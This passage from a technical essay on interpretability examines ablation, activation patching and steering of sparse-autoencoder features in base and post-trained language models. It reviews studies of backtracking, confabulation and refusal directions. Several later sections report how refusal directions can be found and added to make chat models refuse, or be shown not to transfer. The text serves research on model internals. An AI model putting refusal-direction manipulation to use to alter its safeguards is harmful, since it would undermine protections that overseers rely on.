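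Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer in nats (natural-log units). It averaged −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic, which correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%. Both can fall further, so an ablation can have a measurable effect on either task.

The first problem Huang found was in the ablation itself. Each head outputs a separate block of numbers. A matrix then mixes the blocks from all the heads, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its block before the mixing. The existing code Huang was checking did the zeroing after the mixing, when every number already contained contributions from several heads. This code produced a plausible-looking ranking of heads, but the effects it measured across the 144 heads had almost no correlation with those from the correct ablation (r = 0.057),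 and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common.

Using the correct method, Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose effects averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 random sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, whose effects averaged 0.051. No random set reached 0.412, so the p-value was 0.001 for both comparisons, the lowest that 1,000 draws allow.

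These heads matter for copying, but they might matter just as much for other tasks. To check this, Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, with a p-value of 0.078 against random heads. Huang then ran the experiment once more with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result whatever it was. The difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

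Ablating the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on copying, which was 0.139 more than on arithmetic, so the drop on arithmetic was about 0.27 nats. The random sets averaged only about 0.02. A researcher who tested only arithmetic would have found five heads that seem to support it far more than random heads do, in a model that didn't get a single sum right. More likely, these heads affect the model's predictions on most text, because four of the five are in the first two layers and all the later layers build on their output.

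Huang's result doesn't rule out a special role for the heads in copying. The two tasks are hard to compare in nats, because the same change in a word's logit changes its log-probability less when the word is already likely. An ablation that did the same damage to the logits in both tasks would therefore appear to harm arithmetic more. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model that also got no sums right, the difference between the tasks was much larger (0.492 nats, p = 0.001). Huang used only one comparison task, and both models belong to the GPT-2 family.

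### When damage looks like an effect

Log-probability can keep falling after accuracy has reached zero, so it avoids a floor effect but also picks up almost any damage to the model. If ablating a feature changes the log-probability of "I don't know" in the base model, either the feature affects the output in some way or the edit has disturbed something else. Neither would mean that the feature has a causal role in treating made-up people differently, since the base model doesn't do this.

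Logit differences are also sensitive to damage. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an edit that makes the model less confident overall will weaken its preference for the answer it currently favours, which shifts the logit difference towards the other answer. Suppose a patch adds no information about made-up people but shrinks every logit difference by 10%. In the corrupted run of the post-trained model, the difference moves from −2.0 to −1.8, for a score of 0.04. In the base model, it moves from −4.1 to −3.69, for a score of 4.1. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two logits separately, which would show whether "I don't know" had become more likely or the ordinary answer had become less likely.

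They also suggest computing several measures, since the choice of measure can change the result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts. The last token of the subject's name looked much more important when they measured the probability of the answer than when they measured the logit difference.

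The replacement value matters too. The output of an attention head on a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + \big(h(x) - \mu\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a set of prompts. Mean ablation removes only the second part, which varies from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation also removes the average, which later layers may have learned to rely on. The head's output was probably never exactly zero during training, so the effect of zeroing it may have little to do with what the head normally contributes.

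An independent researcher's experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. The researcher was looking for the attention head that drives an SAE feature that is active when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Setting one head to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57%, far more than zeroing any other reported head did, which looked like a simple circuit of one head and one feature. But setting the same head to its average (mean ablation) raised the activation by 7%, and no head changed it by more than about 14% under mean ablation.

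The obvious explanation is that the 57% was mostly damage, but mean ablation may instead have left the head's contribution in place. The researcher calculated the average over the test prompts, all of which contained a repeated word. If the head contributes about the same amount to the feature on every such prompt, the average includes that contribution. Averaging over texts with and without repetition would help to tell these explanations apart. For the same reason, someone ablating a head in the invented base model should average over prompts about both made-up and real people.

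Matched controls help separate damage from a real effect, but Huang's arithmetic result shows that beating random heads isn't enough. The effect also has to be larger on the cases the feature is supposed to be about. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) applies this requirement to features that seem to detect ungrammatical sentences. Ablating them has to make ungrammatical sentences more likely, leave grammatical ones roughly as likely as before, and affect the ungrammatical ones more. The study also ablates the same number of randomly chosen features for comparison. The SAE stays in place in every run, including the baseline, so its reconstruction error can't explain the differences between runs.

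In the invented example, the equivalent quantity is

$$\big(m^{\text{ablated}}_{\text{made-up}} - m_{\text{made-up}}\big) - \big(m^{\text{ablated}}_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{real}}\big)$$

If the ablation shifts both groups by the same amount, the contrast between them does not change, however large the shift. If it moves made-up people from −4.0 to −4.1 and leaves real people at −4.1, the contrast changes by −0.1, which removes all of the base model's tiny contrast. With enough questions, the researcher might show that this change is larger than the effect of matched controls. They would then have found that the base model does show the behaviour very faintly, and that the feature contributes to it. This is the most that ablation can show about the behaviour itself in such a model, and it is possible only if the model has some contrast, however small.

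The controls should also be run in the model under test. To check whether general damage could explain their result, Aamir and Bin Adil ablated a direction that had failed their validation test, and found no detectable effect (−2.1 points, with an interval from −5.9 to +2.1). But they ran this control in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found their main effect in a larger 7B model, so removing an unrelated direction from the 7B model might also have changed its answers.

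### Removing French from a model that writes it

Ablation is much easier to interpret when the model has the behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports an experiment on Google's Gemma 3, which can write and understand French. Ablating a single French-specific SAE feature suppressed the model's production of French but did not impair its comprehension of French or its results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper concludes that such edits change what a model tends to say but not what it knows.

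The test works because Gemma 3 wrote French before the ablation, so there was a behaviour to remove. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, since it would probably have lowered the other two measures too. The result is therefore good evidence that the model's production of French depended on the feature. It doesn't prove that the feature has no part in comprehension, because other features may compensate for its absence.

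A model might instead understand French but always reply in English. Ablating its French feature could give the same results: no French in the output, normal comprehension and normal MMLU scores. But the lack of French would be no evidence about the feature in this case, because the model didn't write any before the ablation either. A researcher who only measured the model after the ablation couldn't tell the two cases apart.

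The study's distinction between a model's output and the information it represents also applies to the hypothetical base model. An ablation that leaves the 2% rate unchanged is not evidence that the model represents made-up and real people in the same way.

### Why a successful patch does not show necessity

Suppose a researcher patches an activation into the base model and "I don't know" becomes much more likely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that patching can't support the claim that such an activation is the mechanism behind the reply, even in models that show the behaviour.

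The argument uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. The lowest level is association (whether a feature is active when the behaviour occurs). The next is intervention (whether changing the feature changes the behaviour). The highest is counterfactuals (whether the output on a given prompt would have been different if the feature had been different). Evidence from one level isn't enough to answer a question at a higher level.

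Joshi and colleagues place activation patching at the second level. If $S$ is the set of components that the researcher patches and $\tilde h_S$ is the value they write into it, a successful patch establishes that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h_S := \tilde h_S), x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_x\big[p(y \mid x)\big]$$

In words, setting $S$ to this value changes the output on average over the prompts tested. Calling $S$ "the mechanism" implies two further things: that the model needs $S$ for the behaviour, and that no other part of the model could produce it. The patch shows neither, because a different set of components might have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues count necessity as a counterfactual claim about a specific prompt $x_0$, that the output would have changed without $S$:

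$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

To settle it, they argue, a researcher also needs to specify what stays fixed when $S$ is removed.

A researcher can run a language model on the same prompt twice, with and without $S$, and compare the logits directly, whereas nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient in a medical trial. For a given replacement value, this comparison seems to answer the counterfactual question, as long as the researcher states whether later layers are free to react to the change. Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this. They list as an open question when patching gives the same answer as a true counterfactual, and they recommend using both restoring and disrupting patches as a practical step towards showing necessity. Their conclusion still holds in a narrower form. A restoring patch alone can't show necessity, and a disrupting patch can show it only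 for the prompts and replacement values tested.

They also checked how often researchers overstate such results. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They call these mismatches potential gaps because the figure depends on how they interpreted common verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use more loosely.

In a base model, a feature can't be necessary for a behaviour the model lacks, because the condition for necessity compares the model's output with $S$ to its output without it. Suppose the base model answers a question about Florence Einstein with "Vienna", and ablating the feature changes this to "London". The feature was necessary for "Vienna" on that prompt, but it can't have been necessary for "I don't know", because the model didn't say that.

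Ablation and patching work as usual on any distinction the base model does make, such as being less sure of Florence Einstein's birthplace than of Florence Nightingale's. Ablating the feature might make the model equally confident about both. If ablating matched controls didn't have this effect, and the model's confidence about real people stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the feature contributes to how the model guesses birthplaces. It wouldn't show whether the feature has anything to do with saying "I don't know".

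## What does it show if steering produces a behaviour the model never shows by itself?

Steering can give a positive result even when the model lacks the behaviour that ablation and patching need, because the researcher adds the change to the activations directly. In the invented base model, adding the direction of the made-up-name feature might raise the rate of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 60%, a rise that the floor effect wouldn't hide.

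Producing the behaviour by steering would show that a path exists through the model from the steering direction to the reply, at the strength and on the prompts tested, but not that the model uses this path on ordinary text.

### How little it takes for a path to exist

Some directions will raise a given reply in any language model. After the last layer, and leaving aside a rescaling step, the model computes the logit of each token $t$ by comparing the residual stream $a$ with a fixed vector $u_t$:

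$$\text{logit}_t = u_t \cdot a$$

Adding $\alpha u_t$ to the residual stream raises the logit of token $t$ by $\alpha \lVert u_t \rVert^2$, whatever the model has learned about made-up people. Steering at an earlier layer is more informative if later layers have to turn the direction into the reply. But each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction that happens to resemble $u_t$ can reach the output without later layers transforming it.

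Comparing the steering strength with the feature's natural strength helps to interpret the result. If the feature never exceeds 10 on ordinary text and the reply appears only at 50, steering has pushed the model outside its normal range. If the reply appears at 10, the result is harder to explain, because made-up names may already bring the feature to about 10, yet the base model doesn't give the reply. Another component may cancel the effect on those questions. Or the feature may be naturally active only on the name, while the researcher added its direction at every token of the prompt and the answer, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do, for example.

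### The subspace illusion

An intervention can also give exactly the expected result through a part of the model that is normally unused. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen when researchers patch along a single direction $v$ instead of copying a whole activation. The patch changes only how far the activation extends along $v$:

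$$a' = a + (v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a)\, v$$

Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. $h_1$ is disconnected, meaning that it copies the input but has no effect on the output. $h_2$ is always zero, but it is called dormant because the output would change if it weren't. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

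Suppose the destination run has $x = 1$ and the source run has $x = 5$.

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the source's component along $v$ is $5/\sqrt{2}$ and the destination's is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt{2})v = (2, 2, 0)$. The difference comes entirely from $h_1$, but the patch splits it equally between $h_1$ and $h_2$. This sets $h_2$ to 2, which adds 4 to the output. Judged by the output, the patch is as successful as patching $h_3$, although $h_2$ plays no part in the network's normal operation.

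Steering makes this kind of result even easier to produce. Patching $h_2$ alone does nothing because it is zero in both runs, so the patch needs a difference in $h_1$ to have any effect. In steering, the researcher chooses the size of the change, and adding 2 to $h_2$ gives an output of 5. An SAE feature's direction is unlikely to be completely dormant, since the SAE learned it from activations the model produced. But steering can still push the model far beyond those activations.

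Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands something over, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient. They used optimisation to find a direction in one MLP layer (a block of artificial neurons) that would shift the prediction towards "John" when patched. Earlier research had found that this layer contributes little to the task.

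Patching the direction reduced the logit difference in favour of "Mary" by 46.7% on average. At least three quarters of the dimensions of the layer's hidden activations have no effect on its output, so the researchers could remove the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions. The reduction then fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer *increased* the difference by 8%. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the difference by 141%, and still by 128% after they removed the part that doesn't affect the relevant attention heads. Patching the whole residual stream reduced it by 124%. They also found an even stronger direction in the MLP layer after replacing its weights with random matrices, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the layer has learned.

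### What remains in dispute

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the illusion in two settings, this task and factual recall. They argued that it should be widespread, because any unused MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream is likely to contain such a direction. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Wu and colleagues wrote a reply disputing how common the illusion is in practice.

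What should count as an illusion is also debatable. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their toy network are artificial. The hidden activation $(1, 0, 1)$ can be split into a part along $v$, $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which contributes 1 to the output, and a remainder, $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, which contributes 0. On this description, $v$ carries the whole signal, just as $h_3$ did before, and the mathematics doesn't favour either description.

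The GPT-2 result could also mean that two directions in the MLP layer both carry the information and normally cancel out, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is less likely, because the directions appear even when the weights are random and near-exact cancellation should be rare. They acknowledge that their argument treats components such as MLP layers as the right units of explanation.

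*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. It includes synthetic examples in which this activates a hidden pathway and still produces the behaviour the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* uses pathways deliberately added to a real model without changing its ordinary answers to the benchmark prompts. Because the correct explanation is known, researchers can score methods for detecting misleading interventions. However, planted pathways can't show how often the problem arises in an unaltered model.

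The hypothetical base model doesn't say "I don't know" more often about made-up people than about real ones, so the dispute is relevant only to whether the path does anything else on ordinary inputs.

### Producing the words without the distinction

Suppose steering raises the rate of "I don't know" replies to 60% for both made-up and real people. The model now gives the reply far more often, but it still doesn't distinguish between the two groups, so steering has produced the reply without the behaviour under study.

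A small difference in the steered rates isn't enough either. In the earlier example, the logit difference for "I don't know" was −4.0 for a made-up person and −4.1 for a real one. If steering adds 4 to both, they become 0 and −0.1. Assuming the two replies are the only options, the rates rise from 1.8% and 1.6% to 50% and 47.5%. The gap between the groups grows from about 0.2 percentage points to 2.5, but the logit differences are still 0.1 apart, so steering has only made a tiny existing contrast easier to see.

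Multiplying the feature's own strength is a better test than adding the same amount everywhere:

$$a' = a + (k - 1)\, f_j\, d_j$$

With $k = 1$ nothing changes. With $k = 5$ the feature is five times as strong wherever it is already active, and the edit barely affects questions about real people because $f_j$ is close to zero there. If "I don't know" becomes common only for made-up people, the model already distinguished them from real people, and the researcher has strengthened the effect of that distinction on the reply. The result is much closer to the trained behaviour, though the model still doesn't show it without the edit.

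In one of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results, steering removed the difference in vocabulary between a model's answers to introspective questions and its answers to practical requests, such as how to change a tyre. Without steering, Qwen3 1.7B used words such as "consciousness" and "existence" in 75% of its introspective answers and 2.8% of its practical ones. Steering towards three related features together raised both rates to 88.9%, but the text was badly repetitive, so this shows only that the vocabulary spread. The result was cleaner in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering towards a single feature put that model's characteristic vocabulary into 50–80% of its answers to practical requests, up from 0%, and 83% of the steered answers passed the check for intact text.

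*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, presented at ICML 2026) reports a more harmful version of the problem in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. Vicentino wanted to repeat Ferrando and colleagues' work on known and unknown entities, then use a feature that separates the two to improve the model's calibration, so that it would decline only when it lacked an answer. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898). AUROC is the probability that the feature ranks a random known entity and a random unknown one in the right order, and chance is 0.5. Steering with this feature had no detectable effect on calibration.

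Vicentino then ablated 200 features at once, or 0.3% of the dictionary, although the paper's title calls this steering. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations away from that of ablating random sets of the same size, which could easily be mistaken for success, but the ablation made the model confabulate more. When Claude judged the answers, the rate of wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and the rate of correct answers had fallen from 8% to 0%.

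Vicentino concludes that ablating the selected features must have a larger effect than ablating random ones to support a calibration mechanism, but that this alone is not sufficient evidence. The test may also be easy to pass. Most SAE features are inactive on any given token, so ablating 200 random ones may hardly change the activations unless the researcher picks features about as active as the selected ones. The further claim that the 200 selected features form a "hallucination-induction circuit" seems stronger than these figures support, since damaging features that carry facts could produce the same wrong answers.

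Successful steering is also weak evidence that the model represents a concept along the steering direction. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used SAEs to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, covering four steering methods and five layers. Features matching the concept appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The vectors may steer the model without matching its own representation of the concept. But the SAE may lack the right feature, or may break the vectors down badly because it was trained on whole activations and some steering vectors are differences between activations.

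### When steering fails

A failure to induce the behaviour is no easier to interpret. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) tried to steer seven versions of OLMo-3 7B, whose developers have released checkpoints from each stage of training. The method learns small changes to the model's weight matrices instead of adding a vector to its activations. Clark trained these changes on 800 pairs of prompts that differ in whether they tell the model to be honest or dishonest, then tested them on 1,360 yes-or-no moral dilemmas.

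The score, Steering F1, rises when answers flip in the intended direction. It falls when they flip in the wrong direction or when steering flips answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the model's favourite colour. The base model scored 0.0. After supervised fine-tuning, the models divide into an Instruct branch, trained for chat and safety, and a Think branch, trained for reasoning.

| Stage of post-training | Instruct branch | Think branch |
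|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 6.4 |

The OLMo-3 scores are weak evidence that post-training creates something for steering to act on. Clark points out that the effects are small throughout. The same method scored 31.2 on Gemma 3 1B. Clark also reports that scores typically vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 points. If the OLMo-3 scores vary this much, the gap between 0.0 and 6.4 could be mostly noise.

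Clark suggests that the base model couldn't be steered "possibly due to lack of instruction-following". This is plausible because the method learns from differences between the model's activations under the two instructions. If the base model hardly reacts to being told to be honest, the method has little to learn from, and its failure doesn't show whether some other direction would work. But the final Instruct model was trained to follow instructions and scored only 0.3, so this can't be the only cause of a low score. The score of 0.0 is also ambiguous, because steering gets no credit unless intended flips outnumber wrong ones. A model whose answers never changed would score the same as one whose answers flipped equally often in both directions.

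Failure in a base model doesn't rule out an effect after training either, as a direction for backtracking in reasoning models illustrates.

### Prompt format

A base model may also fail because it can't express the response in the format the researcher uses. Chat models receive prompts inside a chat template, a set of special markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave chat-formatted prompts to the base version of Qwen3 1.7B, it produced gibberish. If a researcher steered the base model in this format and counted "I don't know" answers, the count would probably stay near zero regardless of what the feature could do.

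Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore gave the base model plain text with an instruction to answer the question, and kept the template for the chat model. They compared how often the two models used certain words and didn't steer the base model. The word "philosophy", for instance, appeared in fewer than 9% of the base model's answers to introspective questions and 34% of the chat model's. They acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and format. They suggest that showing the base model a few example questions and answers would be fairer, but didn't try it.

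The prompt format can have a large effect. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) measured how often eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models added a disclaimer about being an AI when asked about themselves. In plain text, the base models did this in 12% of answers and the tuned models in 36%. With the chat template, the tuned models did it in 53%. Comparing base models in plain text with tuned models in the template gives a gap of 41 percentage points, which a researcher might attribute entirely to post-training, but the gap is only 24 points when both are tested in plain text.

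Maczan steered three of the tuned models without their template, but didn't steer the base models. Adding a disclaimer direction raised the rate of disclaimers from 28% to 50% in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 33% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 75% in Gemma 2 9B. These rates are at least as high as those with the template and no steering (40%, 52% and 75%). Maczan takes this to suggest that the direction is closely related to the mechanism the template uses. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rate depends on the steering strength, and Maczan chose the strength that gave the largest effect without breaking the text. Two different mechanisms could produce the same rate at some strength.

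Before steering the invented base model, the researcher should check that it can give the reply in the chosen format at all. Showing it a few example questions, some answered with "I don't know", would be enough. If the model never gives the reply even then, a failure to induce it by steering is very weak evidence about the feature.

### Controls for a steering result

Results from a single steering strength can be misleading. In Maczan's experiments with the template, the disclaimer rate was 54% without steering. Adding the direction gave 55% at a strength of 1, 77% at 2, 65% at 3 and 0% at 6, where all the text was broken. A researcher who tested only a strength of 1 would have reported no effect, or, testing only 6, would have concluded that the direction suppresses disclaimers.

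Researchers also need to steer in both directions. If a feature promotes a reply, adding its direction should make the reply more common and subtracting that direction should make the reply less common, at least at moderate strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the disclaimer rate in Qwen3 1.7B fell from 88% to 3% at the strongest negative setting and to 0% at the strongest positive one. Testing only the negative setting would have appeared to confirm the feature's label.

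Steering with a random direction of equal size shows how much of an effect comes from the disturbance alone, which can be a lot. In Maczan's study, a random direction did little to Llama and Gemma but lowered the disclaimer rate in Qwen 2.5 7B by 25 points. Subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered Qwen's rate by only 10 points, so that result is no evidence that the direction matters. Adding the direction raised the rate by 30 points, which is harder to explain as disturbance because the random direction lowered the rate.

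The researcher should also read the steered text or measure how varied it is. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a common automatic check, which looks for repeated words and very short answers, flagged no broken text in cases where word variety had fallen to about a third of normal.

Finally, researchers have to run the same steering on inputs outside the category. For the invented model, these would include questions about real people and requests that have nothing to do with people. If the steered model answers "I don't know" when asked for a soup recipe, the direction probably promotes that reply in general rather than specifically for unfamiliar names.

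## Can a feature be idle in the base model and causal after training?

A direction can have no effect on a behaviour in a base model and still help to cause that behaviour after post-training. The clearest published example is self-correction in reasoning models. Studies of refusals and of unfamiliar names suggest the same, though their evidence has gaps. In another case, post-training seems to have created a mechanism that the base model lacked.

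### A direction for backtracking

Reasoning models often drop a line of reasoning partway through a problem and try another, typically after writing "Wait" or "Hmm". Researchers call this backtracking. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied it in the base model Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't backtrack, and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which does. The second model is a version of the first trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

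They had the distilled model solve 300 problems and asked GPT-4o to mark the sentences in which it backtracked. Then they ran both models over these texts and recorded the activations at layer 10 of 32. For each model, they computed a direction from the average activation just before backtracking and the average over the texts in general:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar a_{\text{all}}$$

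"Just before" means roughly 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually at the start of the preceding sentence. The base model only read this text, which another model wrote, so the direction from the base model reflects how it represents the lead-up to the other model's change of mind.

When Ward and colleagues added the base model's direction to the distilled model, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" far more often. The direction worked about as well as the one from the distilled model. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

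A researcher with access only to the base model could have computed the same direction, since the base model can be run on text in which another model backtracks. They would have steered with it, found no backtracking, and probably concluded that the direction had nothing to do with backtracking. That conclusion would have fit the base model's behaviour but been wrong about the distilled model, and testing more prompts wouldn't have corrected it. The same vector had different effects in the two models, so training must have changed how the model responds to it, and no experiment on the base model alone can measure that change.

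The base model's layer-10 direction has no significant positive overlap with the output vectors for "wait" and "but", so it doesn't simply raise their logits. Instead, later layers in the distilled model must turn it into backtracking. Directions from later layers did overlap with those vectors, but they were less effective for steering.

Ward and colleagues compared the backtracking direction with several others in the distilled model, including the average activation, random noise and directions for other reasoning steps, such as deduction. It had a much larger effect than any of them. But random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, so part of the effect may be a general reaction to disturbed activations.

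Ward and colleagues found less support for the idea that the direction normally controls backtracking. It is present in much of the distilled model's text, including many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Steering with it also works only at moderate strengths, not small ones. They suggest that it is one of several signals that jointly trigger backtracking. Their results show that the direction can be sufficient for backtracking, but not that it is necessary.

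Counting keywords is also an imperfect measure. GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the sentences with a keyword were backtracking without steering, and 48% under strong steering. When the researchers read the sentences themselves, they put the figure at about 83%. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, which Ward and colleagues take as a sign that the models share a representation. But one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other and both read the same texts, so many directions computed from average differences in activations would probably be similar in the two models. The difference in steering effects is stronger evidence, although it comes from a single pair of models.

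### Two ways for training to bring a feature into use

The invented example shows what may change during training. Let $w$ be the amount by which one unit of the made-up-name feature raises the logit of "I don't know" relative to an ordinary answer. If the effect is roughly linear, the feature's contribution to the contrast between made-up and real people is

$$\Delta m \approx w\,\big(\bar f_{\text{made-up}} - \bar f_{\text{real}}\big)$$

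where $\bar f$ is the feature's average strength on each group. In the earlier example, this contrast was 0.1 in the base model and 5.0 in the post-trained model. Suppose the whole contrast comes from this feature, and that after training the feature is stronger by 10 on made-up people. Then $w$ is 0.5 in the post-trained model, but there are at least two possibilities for the base model.

| | Gap in feature strength | $w$ | Contrast |
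|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Base model, if training changed the feature's effect | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Base model, if training changed when the feature is active | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The two versions of the base model behave identically on ordinary questions but differently under steering. Adding 10 units of the feature on a question about a made-up person raises the logit difference from −4.0 to −3.9 if training changed the feature's effect, and to 1.0 if training changed when the feature is active. If the two replies are the only options, the probability of "I don't know" becomes 2% in the first case and 73% in the second.

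The backtracking direction seems to belong in the second row. The researchers found it because the base model's activations already differed along it before backtracking, but adding more of it to the base model had no effect on backtracking. A successful steering experiment in a base model would fit the third row, where the path to the output already exists but the feature is inactive on the relevant inputs. Training may also change both quantities at once.

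### Harmful requests before and after refusal training

Refusal of harmful requests is more complicated, partly because base models don't lack it entirely. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that base Llama 3.1 8B began its answer with a phrase such as "I can't" on 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. The difference between the two rates was 20 percentage points in the base model and 98 in the Instruct version.

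In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found an early sign that post-training builds on existing representations. For each of 13 chat models, they computed the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this "refusal direction" to the chat models' activations made them decline harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga. The corresponding base models already separated harmful from harmless requests along the same direction. A base model can therefore carry the relevant information without the behaviour that later depends on it.

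*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that training mostly changes which inputs activate existing features. The researchers trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The SAEs still reconstructed the activations fairly well, leaving about 7–8% more of the variation unexplained than on the base models' own kind of text. But on tokens that the base and chat models represented differently (cosine similarity below 0.9), only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

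They then examined refusal in Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE trained on the base model. They ranked its features by how much more strongly they activated on harmful requests than on harmless requests, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 of the top 64 features appeared in both lists. From each list, they built the best approximation to the chat model's refusal direction and added it to the chat model on harmless requests. The approximation from the chat model's list caused refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% of the time for the one from the base model's list.

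A researcher who had used the base model to choose which features to study would have picked mostly the wrong ones, even though the right ones were in the same dictionary. The invented example has the same problem, because a feature that is active on made-up names before training may not be the one the model uses afterwards.

But the comparison favours the chat model's list. The refusal direction is a difference between the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, so features that differ most on those activations should match it better. The prompts also differed. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the last token of its chat template and the base model's at a line break after the request, so some of the features may have differed because of the format rather than the training.

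The match was also only partial. With 64 features, the approximation from the chat model's list had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base model's list. Both are well above chance, since 64 random directions in a space of this size would typically reach no more than about 0.17. But these features leave much of the refusal direction unexplained, and some of it could be new. The researchers also didn't steer the base model with the features from the chat model's list, so we can't tell whether those features could already have caused refusals if they had been active.

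### When the base model's direction stops working

Du and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about whether refusal directions survive training. They computed a refusal direction in each of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only (SFT), and the Instruct model. They then added a direction to each model and measured how often it refused harmless requests.

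| Model steered | No steering | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction caused refusals in the base model but almost none in the Instruct model, which is nearly the reverse of the backtracking result. A strong effect in the base model therefore may not persist after training.

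The direction worked in the SFT model, which doesn't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that it transfers poorly to both trained models. Their finding that neither model's usual refusals of harmful requests depended on the base model's direction supports that conclusion better. The three models don't form a single training sequence, because the SFT model comes from a separate project, Tülu 3, and isn't the starting point for Meta's Instruct model. The table therefore can't show that supervised training preserved the direction and later stages replaced it. The researchers also added each direction at its natural length, so scaling up the base model's direction might have had more effect in the Instruct model.

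Other evidence suggests the change is real. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the direction for harmful requests in base OLMo-3 and the refusal direction in the trained model. By contrast, Du and colleagues found that a direction separating true statements from false ones remained very similar after training. Adding the base model's truth direction to the Instruct model changed its true-or-false judgements about as effectively as adding the Instruct model's own. Whether a direction survives training therefore seems to depend on the concept.

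These results can be reconciled with those of Arditi and colleagues, because two groups of requests may be easy to separate along a direction that is nearly at right angles to the difference between their averages. Suppose the averages are 10 units apart in the base model, and the direction between them has a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the refusal direction learned later. The averages are then 10 × 0.155 = 1.55 units apart along the later direction. If individual requests typically vary by only 0.5 units along it, the gap is about three times the spread, and the groups barely overlap along that direction even in the base model.

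The base and trained directions may also represent different things. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes a direction for whether a request is harmful from a direction for whether the model will refuse it. The harmfulness direction comes from activations at the end of the request, and the refusal direction from a token after it. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests makes Llama 3 refuse nearly all of them (94% and 100%, at the best layer for each). But in a prompting task designed to tell them apart, the two directions have opposite effects.

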